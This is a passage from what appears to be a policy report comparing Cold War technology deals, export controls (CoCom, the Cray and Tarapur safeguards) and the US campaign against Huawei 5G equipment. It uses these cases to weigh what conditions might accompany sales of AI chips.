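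Public ownership was a serious obstacle in Washington. A presidential committee under the retired general Lucius Clay had advised against aid for state enterprises that competed with private ones. President Kennedy backed the project anyway, but in August 1963 Congress put a clause in its foreign aid bill that would have barred aid to Bokaro for a year. Parliament of India's *Oral Answers* (1963) records that on 11 September the minister announced India was withdrawing its request, to avoid embarrassing either government and losing more time. The minister added that India had no specific offer from any other country.

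The CIA had predicted two weeks earlier that India would probably turn to Moscow, but it doubted how well Moscow could replace the American offer. The American design called for 170-ton steelmaking furnaces (basic oxygen converters), and the largest the Soviets had built were 100 tons. The Soviets were further behind in machinery for rolling and finishing steel. To equip Bokaro, they would have had to more than double their total aid to India and take machinery from their own steel programme, which was already late. The CIA still thought the political advantage might outweigh these difficulties.

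In November 1963, Komer (1963) reported to Kennedy in *Memorandum From Robert W. Komer of the National Security Council Staff* that Chester Bowles, the American ambassador in Delhi, feared the Soviets would take the credit with an offer far below the $500 million that Congress had balked at. In 1965 the Soviet Union did agree to build Bokaro, with a loan of about $210 million. It also wanted control, and India accepted Soviet designers taking over much of the work it had given to an Indian consulting firm. The mill was due to start up in January 1968 under the American plan, but the first blast furnace at Soviet-built Bokaro went into operation in 1972.

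The United States never asked India to give up the Soviet-built plant at Bhilai, so Bokaro wasn't a forced choice. India lost the American offer because the administration could not get Congress to approve it. In the bargaining model's terms, the value of American technology was high and the chance of receiving it was low. India accepted the Soviet substitute, although it was late and technically worse.

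### India's MiG-21s

India sought supersonic fighters to counter the F-104s that the United States had supplied to Pakistan, India's rival and an American ally, according to the Vivekananda International Foundation's *The historical record sheds positive light on JFK*. In 1962 India chose the Soviet MiG-21. The United States and Britain tried to dissuade it, but they did not match the Soviet offer, which let India pay in rupees and build the aircraft under licence.

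Moscow asked for no alliance but gained a customer that relied on Soviet designs and parts for decades. India lost little American support by choosing Soviet MiGs. Time magazine put American aid to India in 1962 at $775 million, more than any other country received, and after China attacked India that October, the United States and Britain sent emergency military supplies. The decision would be better evidence about forced choices if Washington had threatened to end its aid unless India dropped the MiGs.

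### When choosing a side paid

Egypt later moved from the Soviet Union toward the United States. In 1972 President Anwar Sadat, frustrated that Moscow would not supply the offensive weapons he wanted, expelled thousands of Soviet military advisers without first securing anything from Washington. After the 1973 war with Israel, he turned to American mediation, and in 1976 he cancelled Egypt's friendship treaty with the Soviet Union. Under the 1979 peace treaty, Egypt regained the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had occupied since 1967, and American arms and aid followed. Military aid alone later settled at about $1.3 billion a year.

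The United States asked Egypt to make peace with Israel and wanted the Soviets out of the country. Egypt's fallback was to stay with Moscow, which could supply tanks but could not persuade Israel to leave Sinai. This is the best historical support for the view that exclusivity can work, since the arrangement survived Sadat's assassination and later changes of government. But Sadat had begun to break with Moscow before any American offer, and the Soviets could not match American influence over Israel.

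Changing patrons was difficult. Egypt's air force still flew Soviet aircraft, and Sadat complained in 1976 that Moscow had stopped India from supplying parts for them. If he was right, India was following a Soviet safeguard condition, a limit on re-exports, while remaining non-aligned.

Iran, then a Gulf monarchy, aligned openly from the start. It joined the Baghdad Pact in 1955, and in 1972 President Nixon agreed to sell the Shah almost any non-nuclear weapon he wanted. Iran became the only foreign country to receive the F-14, then the US Navy's newest fighter, partly because it had the oil money to pay for it. The Shah also kept dealing with the Soviet Union. In 1966 Iran contracted with Moscow for a steel mill at Isfahan, which it paid for with natural gas, and it bought some Soviet army equipment soon afterwards. Washington tolerated both deals. The 1979 revolution left the F-14s in the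 hands of a hostile government, so even an open alliance did not secure the technology for long.

Aid totals are harder to interpret. Pakistan, an ally, received $404 million from the United States in 1962, about half of what non-aligned India got. But Pakistan had roughly 100 million people to India's 450 million, so it received more than twice as much per head, as well as the F-104s.

### How far the comparison holds for AI chips

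The Aswan dam is a poor guide to AI chips, because the Soviet Union could build a dam that did everything Egypt wanted. India's Bokaro steel plant is a closer comparison, because Soviet equipment was less advanced and Soviet factories were needed at home. China is in a similar position with chips. India's decision shows that a government may accept a second-best supplier once the first has let it down.

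How much it matters that a supplier is second-best depends on what the buyer needs. Bokaro's steel could replace imports even if the mill was old-fashioned, and the CIA expected it to save India about $200 million a year in foreign exchange. Likewise, a ministry running an open model for its own clerks could manage with slower chips, but a Gulf company selling computing power to the world's leading AI laboratories would lose its customers. Washington should therefore find it easier to extract concessions from the Gulf company than it did from Nasser or India.

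A finished dam also needs little from its builder, whereas AI chips become outdated within a few years and depend on the supplier's software in the meantime. The supplier therefore gets repeated chances to enforce its conditions, and the buyer gets repeated chances to switch to the rival if it has caught up by then. Fighter aircraft are more like chips in this respect because their owners keep needing parts, as Egypt did.

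The comparison with AI chips is weakest on safeguards. Projects like the Aswan dam or a steel mill could not be moved to a third country or rented out to customers abroad, so the conditions on them were mostly about money and management. Nuclear fuel and export-controlled computers are closer to AI chips, because their suppliers worried about where the goods went and how buyers used them.

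## Cold War safeguards accepted without an alliance

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies tried to keep advanced computers, machine tools and nuclear equipment away from the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Several countries that refused to join, including India, which bought most of its weapons from Moscow, still accepted American rules on where such goods could go and who could use them. Washington did not make these countries stop trading with the Soviet Union, so their record shows what safeguards can achieve without a demand to cut off a rival.

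### How CoCom worked

CoCom had no treaty, and its members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and later Australia. They kept three lists, for munitions, nuclear items and "dual-use" goods (civilian goods with military uses), according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). One ground for listing a dual-use item was a Soviet-bloc shortage too large to close in a reasonable time during a war.

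CoCom decisions needed consensus, so any member could block a change to the control lists. According to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, the approval a sale needed depended on how advanced the item was. To sell the most advanced listed goods to a Soviet-bloc buyer, a company needed the consent of its own government and every other member. For less advanced goods, its government only had to notify CoCom 30 days before shipment. For the least advanced, the government could approve the sale alone and report it afterwards.

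Members also had to stop goods from reaching the bloc through a third country. The importer's government issued an import certificate, taking responsibility for preventing re-export to a barred destination. A delivery verification then confirmed that the goods had arrived. Buyers in some other countries only signed a statement of how they would use the goods.

The United States required foreign owners of controlled American goods to get its permission before re-exporting them, and sometimes before exporting products that contained American parts. Violators risked fines and the loss of all access to American exports. No other member claimed such powers over its dual-use goods, and Canada, France and Britain passed laws to resist the American controls.

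### Why neutral countries mattered

Sweden and Switzerland could make many of the goods that CoCom members had stopped selling to the East. Jensen-Eriksen (2019) found in *No room for neutrality?* that during the Korean War, neutral countries supplied about half of non-communist countries' exports to socialist Europe. Czechoslovak officials tried to buy through Sweden and Switzerland what they could no longer get directly from CoCom countries. This trade also weakened the alliance, since its European members were unwilling to restrict goods that the Soviets could buy elsewhere.

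Sweden agreed in October 1950 not to re-export Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. The United States also wanted limits on exports of Swedish-made goods, and it restricted and delayed sales of strategic materials to Sweden until it got them. In June 1951 the Swedes gave unofficial assurances that they would avoid such exports if possible. Swedish officials told companies to say they lacked capacity or raw materials when they refused communist customers, instead of giving the real reason. Switzerland had offered to hold its own strategic exports at the level of 1949–50. After the Americans blocked many Swiss purchases, Switzerland accepted a lower ceiling in an oral agreement in July 1951.

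Finland made no agreement with the Americans, even an unofficial one. Its officials and industrialists worked with American diplomats to keep Western goods from going east, and in 1950 Washington reported no evidence of diversion. But Finland refused to stop selling the Soviets Finnish-made tankers and copper. It sent a fifth to a quarter of its exports to communist countries and had a long border with the Soviet Union. CoCom members did not press Finland hard, partly because they feared strict controls would drive Finland and Austria towards the Soviet bloc.

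These governments agreed more readily to restrict re-exports of other countries' goods than exports of their own. A neutral country that promised not to resell American machine tools lost little more than the profit on resale, but it lost a customer if it promised not to sell its own ships.

Jensen-Eriksen thinks the neutrals cooperated mainly because they had to, but adds that many of their officials and businessmen also feared communism. Some of the behaviour attributed to American pressure would therefore have happened anyway. The arrangements suited both sides because, as the historian Birgit Karlsson put it, Washington cared more about the content of Swedish policy, and Sweden more about its form. The neutrals could even be stricter than the allies. Poland once failed to buy ball bearings from Sweden and got them from NATO countries instead.

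### Better licences for comparable controls

American pressure on the neutrals eased during the détente of the 1970s and returned under President Reagan. In the autumn of 1982 two Pentagon officials, Fred Iklé and Richard Perle, publicly accused Austria of being a gateway for strategic technology, as Rathkolb (2006) recounts in *Austria*. The Commerce Department then tightened its licensing. This hurt Austria because its state company VOEST was setting up a chip factory with an American partner and needed licences, to which Washington attached strict conditions.

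Besides the licensing pressure, the Reagan administration asked Congress for the power to bar companies that broke American export controls from the US market, according to Tech Insider's *Europe Chafes At U.S. Moves To Curb Exports*. In January 1985 a presidential directive let the Pentagon review licences for certain goods bound for 15 non-communist destinations where it thought the risk of diversion was high.

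In July 1985 Congress added a reward in the *Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985*. If talks with a country outside CoCom produced controls "comparable in practice" to CoCom's, the Commerce Department had to license exports to that country as it did exports to members. CoCom had five tests for such controls:

1. import certificates and delivery verification;
2. control of re-exports of CoCom goods;
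3. control of the country's own exports of the same kinds of goods;
4. help with checks before licensing and after shipment;
5. help with enforcement, including in free-trade zones.

Washington granted the benefits in stages as a country made progress, much as it gave the UAE licence-free access to AI chips in 2026. None of the tests required a country to join CoCom or stop buying from the Soviet Union.

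Austria met the tests in stages. In 1984 Chancellor Fred Sinowatz rejected a ban on exporting Austrian-made technology, and an amendment to Austria's trade law covered only imported CoCom goods, so officials handled goods in transit informally. According to American briefing notes from 1987, Austrian authorities had "bent the rules" in 1985 to stop transit shipments. The same approach failed in 1986, when much of a large consignment of computer equipment reached Eastern Europe. In July 1987 Austria agreed to change the law to control transit goods. It exchanged notes on customs cooperation with the United States in August, after which Washington lifted trade restrictions, as Kochinke (1987) reported in *Austrian Cooperation Produces Lifting of U.S. Trade Restrictions*. In 1988 Austria began to require permits for its own high-technology exports, the step it had refused in 1984.

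*Datasaabaffären och amerikansk exportkontrollpolitik* (2024) describes a scandal in which a Swedish company delivered an air traffic control system to the Soviet Union, allegedly in breach of American rules. The Swedish government then adopted an ordinance on re-exporting high technology, which *Sweden* (1986) reproduces.

The National Academies listed when each country received its licensing benefits. There were nine in all, one of them not yet in final form.

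| Country | First benefit | Benefits held by December 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | June 1986 | 8 |
| Sweden | July 1987 | 3 |
| Finland | August 1987 | 8 |
| Singapore | October 1987 | 2 |
| Austria | December 1987 | 4 |

Finland did as well as Switzerland and better than Sweden, although it traded far more with the Soviet Union. This suggests that the rewards depended on a country's controls rather than its ties to Moscow. The National Academies thought that only four kinds of benefit had significant value, however, and Sweden and Singapore received none of those. Fear of losing American supplies probably mattered more to them. The allies as a group offered no economic reward for cooperating and imposed no real penalty for refusing.

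Almost twenty years after CoCom closed, Singapore's *Regulation of Imports and Exports Regulations* (2013) still contained a procedure the committee had asked for, covering import certificates and delivery verification. Singapore also had its own strategic goods law, in force since 2003, which covers transhipment and transit as well as exports, according to Singapore Customs' *Singapore's Strategic Goods Control System*. As a port that depends on trade, Singapore has its own reasons to want to be trusted with sensitive cargo.

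### India buys a supercomputer

India was further from the American camp than any of the European neutrals. It had signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1971 and tested a nuclear device in 1974. It still signed a memorandum of understanding on technology transfer with the United States in November 1984. India promised to protect American technology from diversion and unauthorised re-export, and in return expected faster and more predictable licensing. The Indian government issued import certificates for American goods, as CoCom members did.

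The most important test of the understanding was a supercomputer made by the American company Cray Research. India wanted it to forecast the monsoon, but such a machine could also help design nuclear weapons, and some Americans feared that the Soviets would get access to it. The two sides argued over safeguards for a year before reaching a tentative deal on a $15 million machine, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. In March 1987 Reagan wrote to the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, that the safeguards negotiated in New Delhi the previous December were satisfactory. In the letter, now in the National Security Archive (1987), Reagan asked Gandhi to use his influence in Moscow to help end the war in Afghanistan, but did not ask India to loosen its ties with the Soviets.

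India had asked for the two-processor XMP-24. Washington would release only the smaller XMP-14, and India settled for that in October 1987, days before Gandhi visited Washington, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The Indian government told parliament that the smaller machine met India's needs and used identical processors, and that the two governments would consult regularly so that later sales kept up with technology. Gandhi wrote to Reagan that he hoped for a quick upgrade. India signed the contract in May 1988.

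The conditions on India's Cray supercomputer were unusually intrusive. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that it sat in a weather forecasting centre in New Delhi under direct American security until 1994, and that India could not use it for space or nuclear research. Most American agencies also wanted to bar nationals of CoCom's target countries from the US government's own supercomputers, according to a summary in the CIA's files. Critics in the United States still thought the sale to India reckless. Cray's officials replied that the safeguards were enough to prevent diversion, according to a press report reposted in *delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021). Nobody appears to have shown that India misused the machine.

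India kept to the terms of the Cray deal, but around 1989 the United States refused to sell it another Cray as an upgrade. In 1988, the year it signed for the XMP-14, the Indian government had set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, which unveiled a supercomputer called PARAM in 1991. PARAM linked many British-designed processors in parallel, so India still depended on foreign chips, but it could run the machine without an American guard. India was already hedging in this way while the Cray deal was going well, though the American refusals are often given as the reason for PARAM and surely helped its backers.

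By 1996 Washington had relaxed its restrictions, and the merged company Silicon Graphics–Cray was selling much faster machines in India, which annoyed the local supercomputer industry. India's PARAM may have hastened the change by making it less useful to refuse sales. But cheaper and faster computers were making the old limits pointless everywhere, so PARAM can't have been the only cause.

### Fuel for Tarapur

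In a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply enriched uranium until 1993 for two reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay. India agreed to run them on American fuel alone and to accept safeguards there, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took over in 1971. General Electric built the reactors, which entered commercial service in 1969 with a capacity of 210 megawatts each, according to Business India (1993). The fuel restriction applied only to Tarapur, so India could and did build other reactors with other suppliers.

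The plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, with no inspections, and it called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Sarkar (2019) writes in *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"* that by the summer of 1976 the Ford administration could no longer deny that American-supplied material might have contributed to the test.

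Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told parliament that after September 1980 the act would require countries buying American nuclear fuel to open all their nuclear sites to inspection, including any they had built themselves (Parliament of India, 1981). India had accepted inspectors at Tarapur, but it refused this wider demand and argued that a 1978 law could not change a 1963 agreement. President Carter had promised the Indian parliament in January 1978 that the fuel would come. One more shipment arrived in 1980, but another that Washington had released did not. An American embargo on spare parts also helped cut the Tarapur reactors' capacity to 160 megawatts each.

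In July 1982 the United States proposed that France replace it as supplier under the 1963 terms. India agreed, but France then asked for safeguards to continue after 1993. Rao refused in the debate recorded in the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982). French fuel arrived in May 1983, but the dispute over what would happen after 1993 continued. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a brief by an American anti-proliferation group, urged Washington to suspend the French deliveries while it still could. It argued that by 1993 the threat to stop fuel would be gone and, under India's interpretation, the plutonium in the spent fuel would be free of all restrictions.

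France stopped supplying Tarapur when their agreement expired in October 1993. By then it had joined other nuclear exporters in requiring inspection of all a customer's nuclear sites. Some Indian officials called this a ploy to make India sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993). China had fought India in 1962, but it had not yet joined the exporters' group, and it sold India fuel for the reactors in the mid-1990s. Russia did so later. India claimed its obligations had ended, but in 1994 it made a new agreement with the IAEA that kept Tarapur under inspection.

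The safeguards at Tarapur thus survived a nuclear test, an American cut-off and the end of the original agreement. India gave up little by keeping them, since its weapons programme used other reactors, and without safeguards few countries would have sold it fuel. Washington gained nothing in almost thirty years of demanding inspections at all of India's nuclear sites. In 2006 Congress allowed the president to waive parts of the law for India, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* describes. Under the resulting agreement, India opened 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection and kept the rest, along with its weapons, closed to inspectors. By then Washington also wanted India as a partner against China, so the narrower demand was only part of the reason for the agreement.

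### Why some conditions held

Alliance membership did not guarantee compliance. In the early 1980s a Soviet trade organisation linked to the KGB bought milling machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*. Toshiba Machine of Japan supplied the machines and Kongsberg of Norway supplied their controllers. Both countries were members of CoCom. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Kongsberg's staff restored the first machines to the forbidden standard after they reached Leningrad. In 1984 Toshiba Machine sent four more, described as drilling machines, and Japan's trade ministry let them through without question. Some employees justified the sales by saying that other countries were breaking the rules too.

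An employee of a trading company involved in the sale exposed the affair by writing to CoCom. A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives, but only for supplying parts and software, because the three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had run out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Japan and Norway then tightened their laws.

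CoCom left each member to check its own exporters, and the Japanese ministry accepted the information on the forms. At Tarapur and the New Delhi weather centre, outsiders did the checking, and the rules named a particular site and particular uses. Inspectors could tell whether fuel had left Tarapur, but they could not have verified compliance with a term as broad as "peaceful use". Outside checks and specific rules seem to explain compliance better than alignment does. Both Indian cases were easy to police, however, because a reactor and a supercomputer stay in one place. Thousands of small chips, or customers who rent them from abroad, are much harder to monitor.

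Rewards were better at getting controls started. Austria passed its transit law while it was trying to escape American restrictions, and the law achieved what friendly officials had failed to achieve by bending the rules. But in most of these cases the country also lacked a good fallback. Moscow could not have sold Sweden the American electronics its industry needed, or India a machine as good as the Cray. Washington might have got away with harsher demands, but it mostly didn't make them, so that possibility can't be ruled out from the record.

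Steady supply mattered even where the conditions stayed in force after the supplier stopped delivering. In 1980, members of the Indian parliament pressed the government to cancel the Tarapur agreement because the fuel was not coming. Rao resisted, saying that India gained from parts of the agreement and did not want to be the one to break it. An American shipment arrived within three months, but the next one did not come, and India warned the Americans that it would have to cancel the agreement unless they found a way to save it. France offered fuel in 1982.

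## Huawei and the choice of 5G suppliers

From 2018 the United States asked dozens of governments to keep fifth-generation (5G) mobile equipment from Huawei and ZTE, a smaller, state-owned Chinese competitor, out of their civilian networks altogether. It had rarely made such a demand of Austria or India during the Cold War. Because so many countries faced much the same demand, their responses are better evidence than any Cold War case of what such a demand can achieve.

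The demand to drop Huawei was hard to accept because the company's equipment was cheap and advanced. Huawei still led the world market for core networks in 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Omdia’s 2025 Mobile Core Network Leaders*. The United States had no large maker of 5G radio equipment to offer instead, so a country that dropped Huawei usually had to buy from Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland or Samsung of South Korea.

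### What a 5G supplier controls

A mobile network has two main parts. The radio network consists of the antennas and base stations that connect to phones. The core consists of the computers that identify subscribers, route their calls and data, and give the police access for lawful wiretaps. An operator can buy the two parts from different companies, but each supplier usually maintains its equipment and sends software updates for years.

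The Council on Foreign Relations describes the main fears about Huawei. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law appears to oblige Chinese companies to help the state's intelligence work, so Beijing might use a Huawei network to spy on its users, or order the company to disable the network in a crisis. Huawei denies that it would spy for Beijing. Washington also had a commercial worry, since a country that buys one generation of equipment from Huawei will probably buy the next from it.

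In older networks, operators could treat the core as sensitive and the radio network as fairly harmless. A 5G base station processes data as well as passing it on, and American allies disagreed about how much this mattered. Australia decided in August 2018 that guarding the core was no longer enough and shut out suppliers that a foreign government could direct. ECIPE's *5G and National Security* explains that a supplier may face conflicting orders from its host country and its home intelligence agencies. It notes that American online services were in a similar position after the 2013 revelations about US surveillance. Britain at first thought the distinction between core and radio network still worked, and in January 2020 it barred Huawei from the core and capped its share of the radio network at 35 percent.

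### The American campaign

In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment, and American diplomats began pressing other countries to avoid it. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo threatened to withhold intelligence from countries that used it. The threat had limited effect at first. *U.S. Campaign to Ban Huawei Overseas Stumbles as Allies Resist* (Barnes and Satariano, 2019) reported that even some of America's closest allies rejected the argument that the companies were a security threat.

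In August 2020 the State Department expanded its Clean Network programme, which asked governments and operators to commit to avoid Chinese suppliers. The United States also offered financing. Congress had told the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, to aim a fifth of its lending capacity at competition with China, including in 5G. In January 2021 the US government's development lender agreed to help Ecuador refinance debts to China on terms that included keeping Chinese companies out of Ecuador's telecoms networks.

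Christie, Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2023) judge in *The US Way or Huawei?* that the campaign had some success, especially in the last year of the first Trump administration, when new countries restricted Huawei almost every month. But Washington went beyond threats and offers in May 2020, when the Commerce Department barred chipmakers from using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. British officials then concluded that they could no longer vouch for Huawei's products, because the company would have to switch to unfamiliar parts. In July Britain banned new purchases and told operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by 2027. In the terms of the bargaining model, Washington had made the fallback worse for every country.

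### The Gulf states and the F-35

In 2019 the UAE agreed to have Huawei supply 5G equipment and build hundreds of towers. At the end of the first Trump administration, it agreed to buy $23 billion of American arms, including up to 50 F-35 stealth fighters. According to the Washington Institute's *Unpacking the UAE F-35 Negotiations*, American officials warned that a dense Huawei network near air bases could track the aircraft and gather intelligence on their crews without the host country's knowledge.

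The Biden administration tried to attach security requirements to the UAE's proposed F-35 purchase to protect the jet from Chinese espionage, according to C4ISRNET's *F-35 fighters, 5G networks, and how the UAE is trying to balance*. The UAE suspended talks on the purchase in December 2021. An Emirati official blamed "technical requirements, sovereign operational restrictions, and cost/benefit analysis" (BusinessLIVE, *UAE suspends talks on fighter jets purchase in $23bn weapons deal*, 2021). The Soufan Center's *UAE Balks at F-35 Purchase as Chinese Influence in Gulf Looms Large* (2021) attributes the suspension partly to Emirati objections to limits on the country's relations with China.

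Huawei was only one of the obstacles to the F-35 sale. American intelligence agencies suspected that China was building a military facility at a port near Abu Dhabi. American law protects Israel's military advantage in the region. It also restricts how buyers use American weapons, and the UAE had recently intervened in Yemen, Libya and Somalia. The UAE was also bargaining. Days before a meeting on the F-35, it ordered 80 French Rafale fighters, repeating a tactic from the late 1990s, when buying French Mirages helped it get an F-16 more advanced than the US Air Force's own. So the dispute doesn't show whether the UAE would have dropped Huawei if that had been the only obstacle.

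The UAE did not get the F-35, and in September 2024 an Emirati official told Reuters that the country did not expect to resume talks on the jet, whoever won the coming American election. The UAE also kept Huawei as a supplier. In October 2025 its telecom operator e& announced that it would use Huawei's products to add AI functions to its core network, according to Zawya's *e& brings AI to the heart of 5G-Advanced with Huawei*. The operator has also hired Ericsson to modernise its core, according to Al Bawaba's *Ericsson and e& enter multi-year agreement to modernize 5G Core network*.

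The rest of the UAE's relationship with Washington recovered. The Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026) records that President Biden named the UAE a "major defense partner" in 2024, a status only India had held before. In 2025 the Trump administration notified Congress of sales that included $1.32 billion of helicopters and $130 million of support for the UAE's F-16s, and it licensed exports of advanced AI chips to the country. By then the Emirati AI company G42 had removed its own Huawei equipment, a narrower step than excluding Huawei from the country's phone network, which the UAE had refused to do. The UAE also bought Chinese training jets in 2022 and has held joint air exercises with China since 2023.

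Washington has been more lenient with Saudi Arabia. Saudi operators built their 5G networks with Huawei as well as Ericsson and Nokia, and Christie and colleagues put the kingdom in their most permissive category. In November 2025 three House Democrats, Krishnamoorthi, Courtney and Norcross (2025), asked the administration how far the Saudi defence ministry relied on Huawei and China Telecom, and how it would protect the F-35s it planned to sell. The Pentagon gave the same warning about Chinese telecoms equipment in its assessments (Ynet, *US intelligence fears China could access F-35 technology in $24B Saudi deal*, 2026). In September 2026 the administration still cleared the sale of 48 jets for $24.3 billion (i24NEWS, *US moves ahead with $24.3 billion F-35 sale to Saudi Arabia*, 2026), which Congress had yet to approve (The National, *Trump administration clears way for sale of F-35 fighter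 jets*, 2026). The contract may yet include a safeguard condition that keeps Chinese equipment away from the air bases.

South Korea has operated F-35s since 2019, although LG Uplus, one of its three mobile operators, uses Huawei equipment, which it kept away from American bases. The United States refused Thailand's request for F-35s in 2023, citing training and technical requirements, but many observers suspected that Thailand's ties with China were the real reason. A government watching these decisions could not have told whether dropping Huawei was necessary or sufficient to get the F-35. That uncertainty lowers the value of complying, much as doubts about American promises did in the coercion cases.

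### Southeast Asia's choices

No Gulf or Southeast Asian state covered here openly banned Huawei. Singapore quietly excluded it from its national networks, and Vietnam did the same for several years. Malaysia began with Ericsson as its only supplier, then added a second network with Chinese suppliers. Operators in Thailand, the Philippines and Indonesia bought from both Chinese and European companies, and their governments did not stop them.

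Countries can reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation by excluding Huawei quietly. Sweden banned Huawei openly in 2020, and Ericsson's revenue in China fell 46 percent in 2021, according to a comment posted under IEEE ComSoc's *Malaysia’s U Mobile signs MoU’s with Huawei and ZTE* (2025). Sweden had been more discreet when it limited its strategic exports in 1951. Japan took a similarly discreet approach in 2018 with procurement rules that named no company. *Non-decision decisions in the Huawei 5G dilemma* compares Japan's approach with those of Britain and Germany.

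In June 2020 Singapore's Singtel chose Ericsson for one nationwide 5G network, and a joint venture of StarHub and M1 chose Nokia for the other. Neither choice has changed since. The government said it had excluded no supplier, and a smaller operator, TPG, worked with Huawei on a local network. Washington had already approved the sale of F-35s to Singapore in January 2020, so the jets were not a reward for the 5G decision, though Singapore surely knew what American officials thought of Huawei. The decision did not bring special treatment on AI chips either, since the licensing rule of November 2026 also covers Singapore.

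Vietnam joined the Clean Network in 2020 and committed to avoiding Huawei and ZTE, according to The Star's *Vietnam eyes new 5G deals with Chinese tech firms* (2026). It had its own reasons to be wary of China, having fought a border war with it in 1979 and contested islands with it since, and it kept the pledge for several years.

In April 2025, weeks after the White House announced tariffs on Vietnamese goods, a consortium that included Huawei won a $23 million contract for 5G equipment in Vietnam. ZTE then won at least two antenna contracts together worth more than $20 million, the first in September, a month after the tariffs took effect. The Star's *Huawei, ZTE seal 5G deals in Vietnam after US tariffs* (2025), a Reuters report, could not establish that the tariffs caused the shift toward Chinese suppliers. Vietnam's relations with Beijing were also improving, and it had revived cross-border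 rail projects that it once rejected as security risks. A person at Viettel, the army-owned operator, said Chinese technology was cheaper.

Vietnam's 5G contracts with Chinese companies are small. Ericsson and Nokia supply the core and have built much of the rest of the network, and Huawei lost several other bids in 2025. In February 2026, American officials warned a visiting Vietnamese delegation that relying on untrusted suppliers could jeopardise future investment. The same month, Vietnam approved a trial of the American satellite service Starlink on preferential terms, a typical move for a hedging state. But by March the warnings had not reversed the Chinese contracts, and the police-owned operator Mobifone was discussing others that would give Chinese companies a substantial part of its network outside the big cities.

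Vietnam's signed pledge to exclude the cheaper supplier lasted about five years. It had no outside checks, and operators could break it one tender at a time, so the case supports the view that exclusion demands give a state a continuing reason to drift back to that supplier. The country that made the threat also changed the bargain by imposing tariffs on Vietnam after it had made the concession.

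In 2021 a Malaysian state company, Digital Nasional Berhad, hired Ericsson to build a single national 5G network that all operators would share. The contract was worth about $2.7 billion over ten years. The government's main aim was to avoid duplicating infrastructure, but the decision left Huawei out of the network even though Malaysia had not banned the company.

Anwar Ibrahim's new government in Malaysia decided in 2023 to allow a second 5G network. The American and European Union ambassadors wrote to warn that a role for Huawei could harm national security and deter investors. Malaysia went ahead and selected the operator U Mobile in November 2024, and U Mobile signed memoranda of understanding with Huawei and ZTE in April 2025. Investors were not deterred. In May 2024, with the second network already planned, Microsoft announced $2.2 billion of investment in Malaysian cloud and AI facilities,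 and Google announced $2 billion.

PRIO's *China's Digital Silk Road and Malaysia's Technological Neutrality* describes Southeast Asian states as positioning themselves as technologically neutral while pressure from China and the United States makes this harder. Malaysia kept some freedom to stay neutral by having one network from each side, though this required building two networks.

The Philippines and Thailand are treaty allies of the United States, but both accepted Huawei. The Philippine operator Globe launched 5G service with Huawei equipment in 2019, and China Telecom owns 40 percent of a newer operator, Dito. US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warned in Manila in March 2019 that American forces might be unable to operate near Huawei equipment, but the United States and the Philippines went on to expand their military cooperation. In 2023 the Philippines raised the number of its bases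 open to American forces from five to nine. Thailand opened a 5G test site with Huawei in 2019, and its operators launched commercial service the next year with Chinese and European suppliers. Thailand suffered no obvious penalty, apart from the American refusal to sell it F-35s for reasons that are uncertain.

Indonesia had signed major deals with Huawei by 2021, according to Christie and colleagues. In 2026 Washington put a supplier clause in its trade agreement with Indonesia. The Jakarta Post's *The information technology stakes in the US-Indonesia trade deal* (2026) reports that Article 5.2 commits Indonesia to using only suppliers that do not compromise the security and intellectual property of its networks. The clause covers 5G, 6G, satellites and undersea cables. The newspaper expects it to outlast the tariff provisions, which would leave Indonesia bound by the clause after losing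 some of what it got in return.

### Which countries restricted Huawei

Christie and colleagues used news reports to code the positions on Huawei of 70 of the world's larger economies as of 15 October 2021. Six had banned Huawei fully, 23 had restricted it considerably or had operators that avoided it, 23 were fairly open to it, and 18 used it without apparent restrictions. They then used ordered logit regression, a method for ranked categories, to see which national characteristics were associated with a stricter position.

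Security ties to the United States were the best predictors of a state's position. The table gives the estimated chance of each extreme position, with the other security variables held at their averages.

| Characteristic | Chance of full use | Chance of full ban |
|---|---|---|
| No US alliance or partnership | 41% | 2% |
| US alliance or partnership | 20% | 6% |
| Fewest US troops | 44% | 2% |
| Most US troops | 5% | 25% |
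| No arms imports from the US | 31% | 4% |
| Highest US share of arms imports | 8% | 18% |

The result for alliances is the least certain of the three, since it is significant only at the 10 percent level. Larger economies and bigger military spenders were also stricter. Countries that bought a larger share of their imports from China were somewhat more open to Huawei, but trade with the United States made no difference, nor did distance from Beijing, a rough measure of local threat.

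Because their sample had only 70 countries, the researchers tested power, security ties and trade in separate models. The effect of troops may therefore partly reflect wealth, because the countries with the largest American garrisons, such as Japan, Germany and South Korea, can afford Ericsson. The Gulf is an exception to the pattern. Christie and colleagues put all five Gulf monarchies in their sample in the "full use" category, although several host thousands of American troops.

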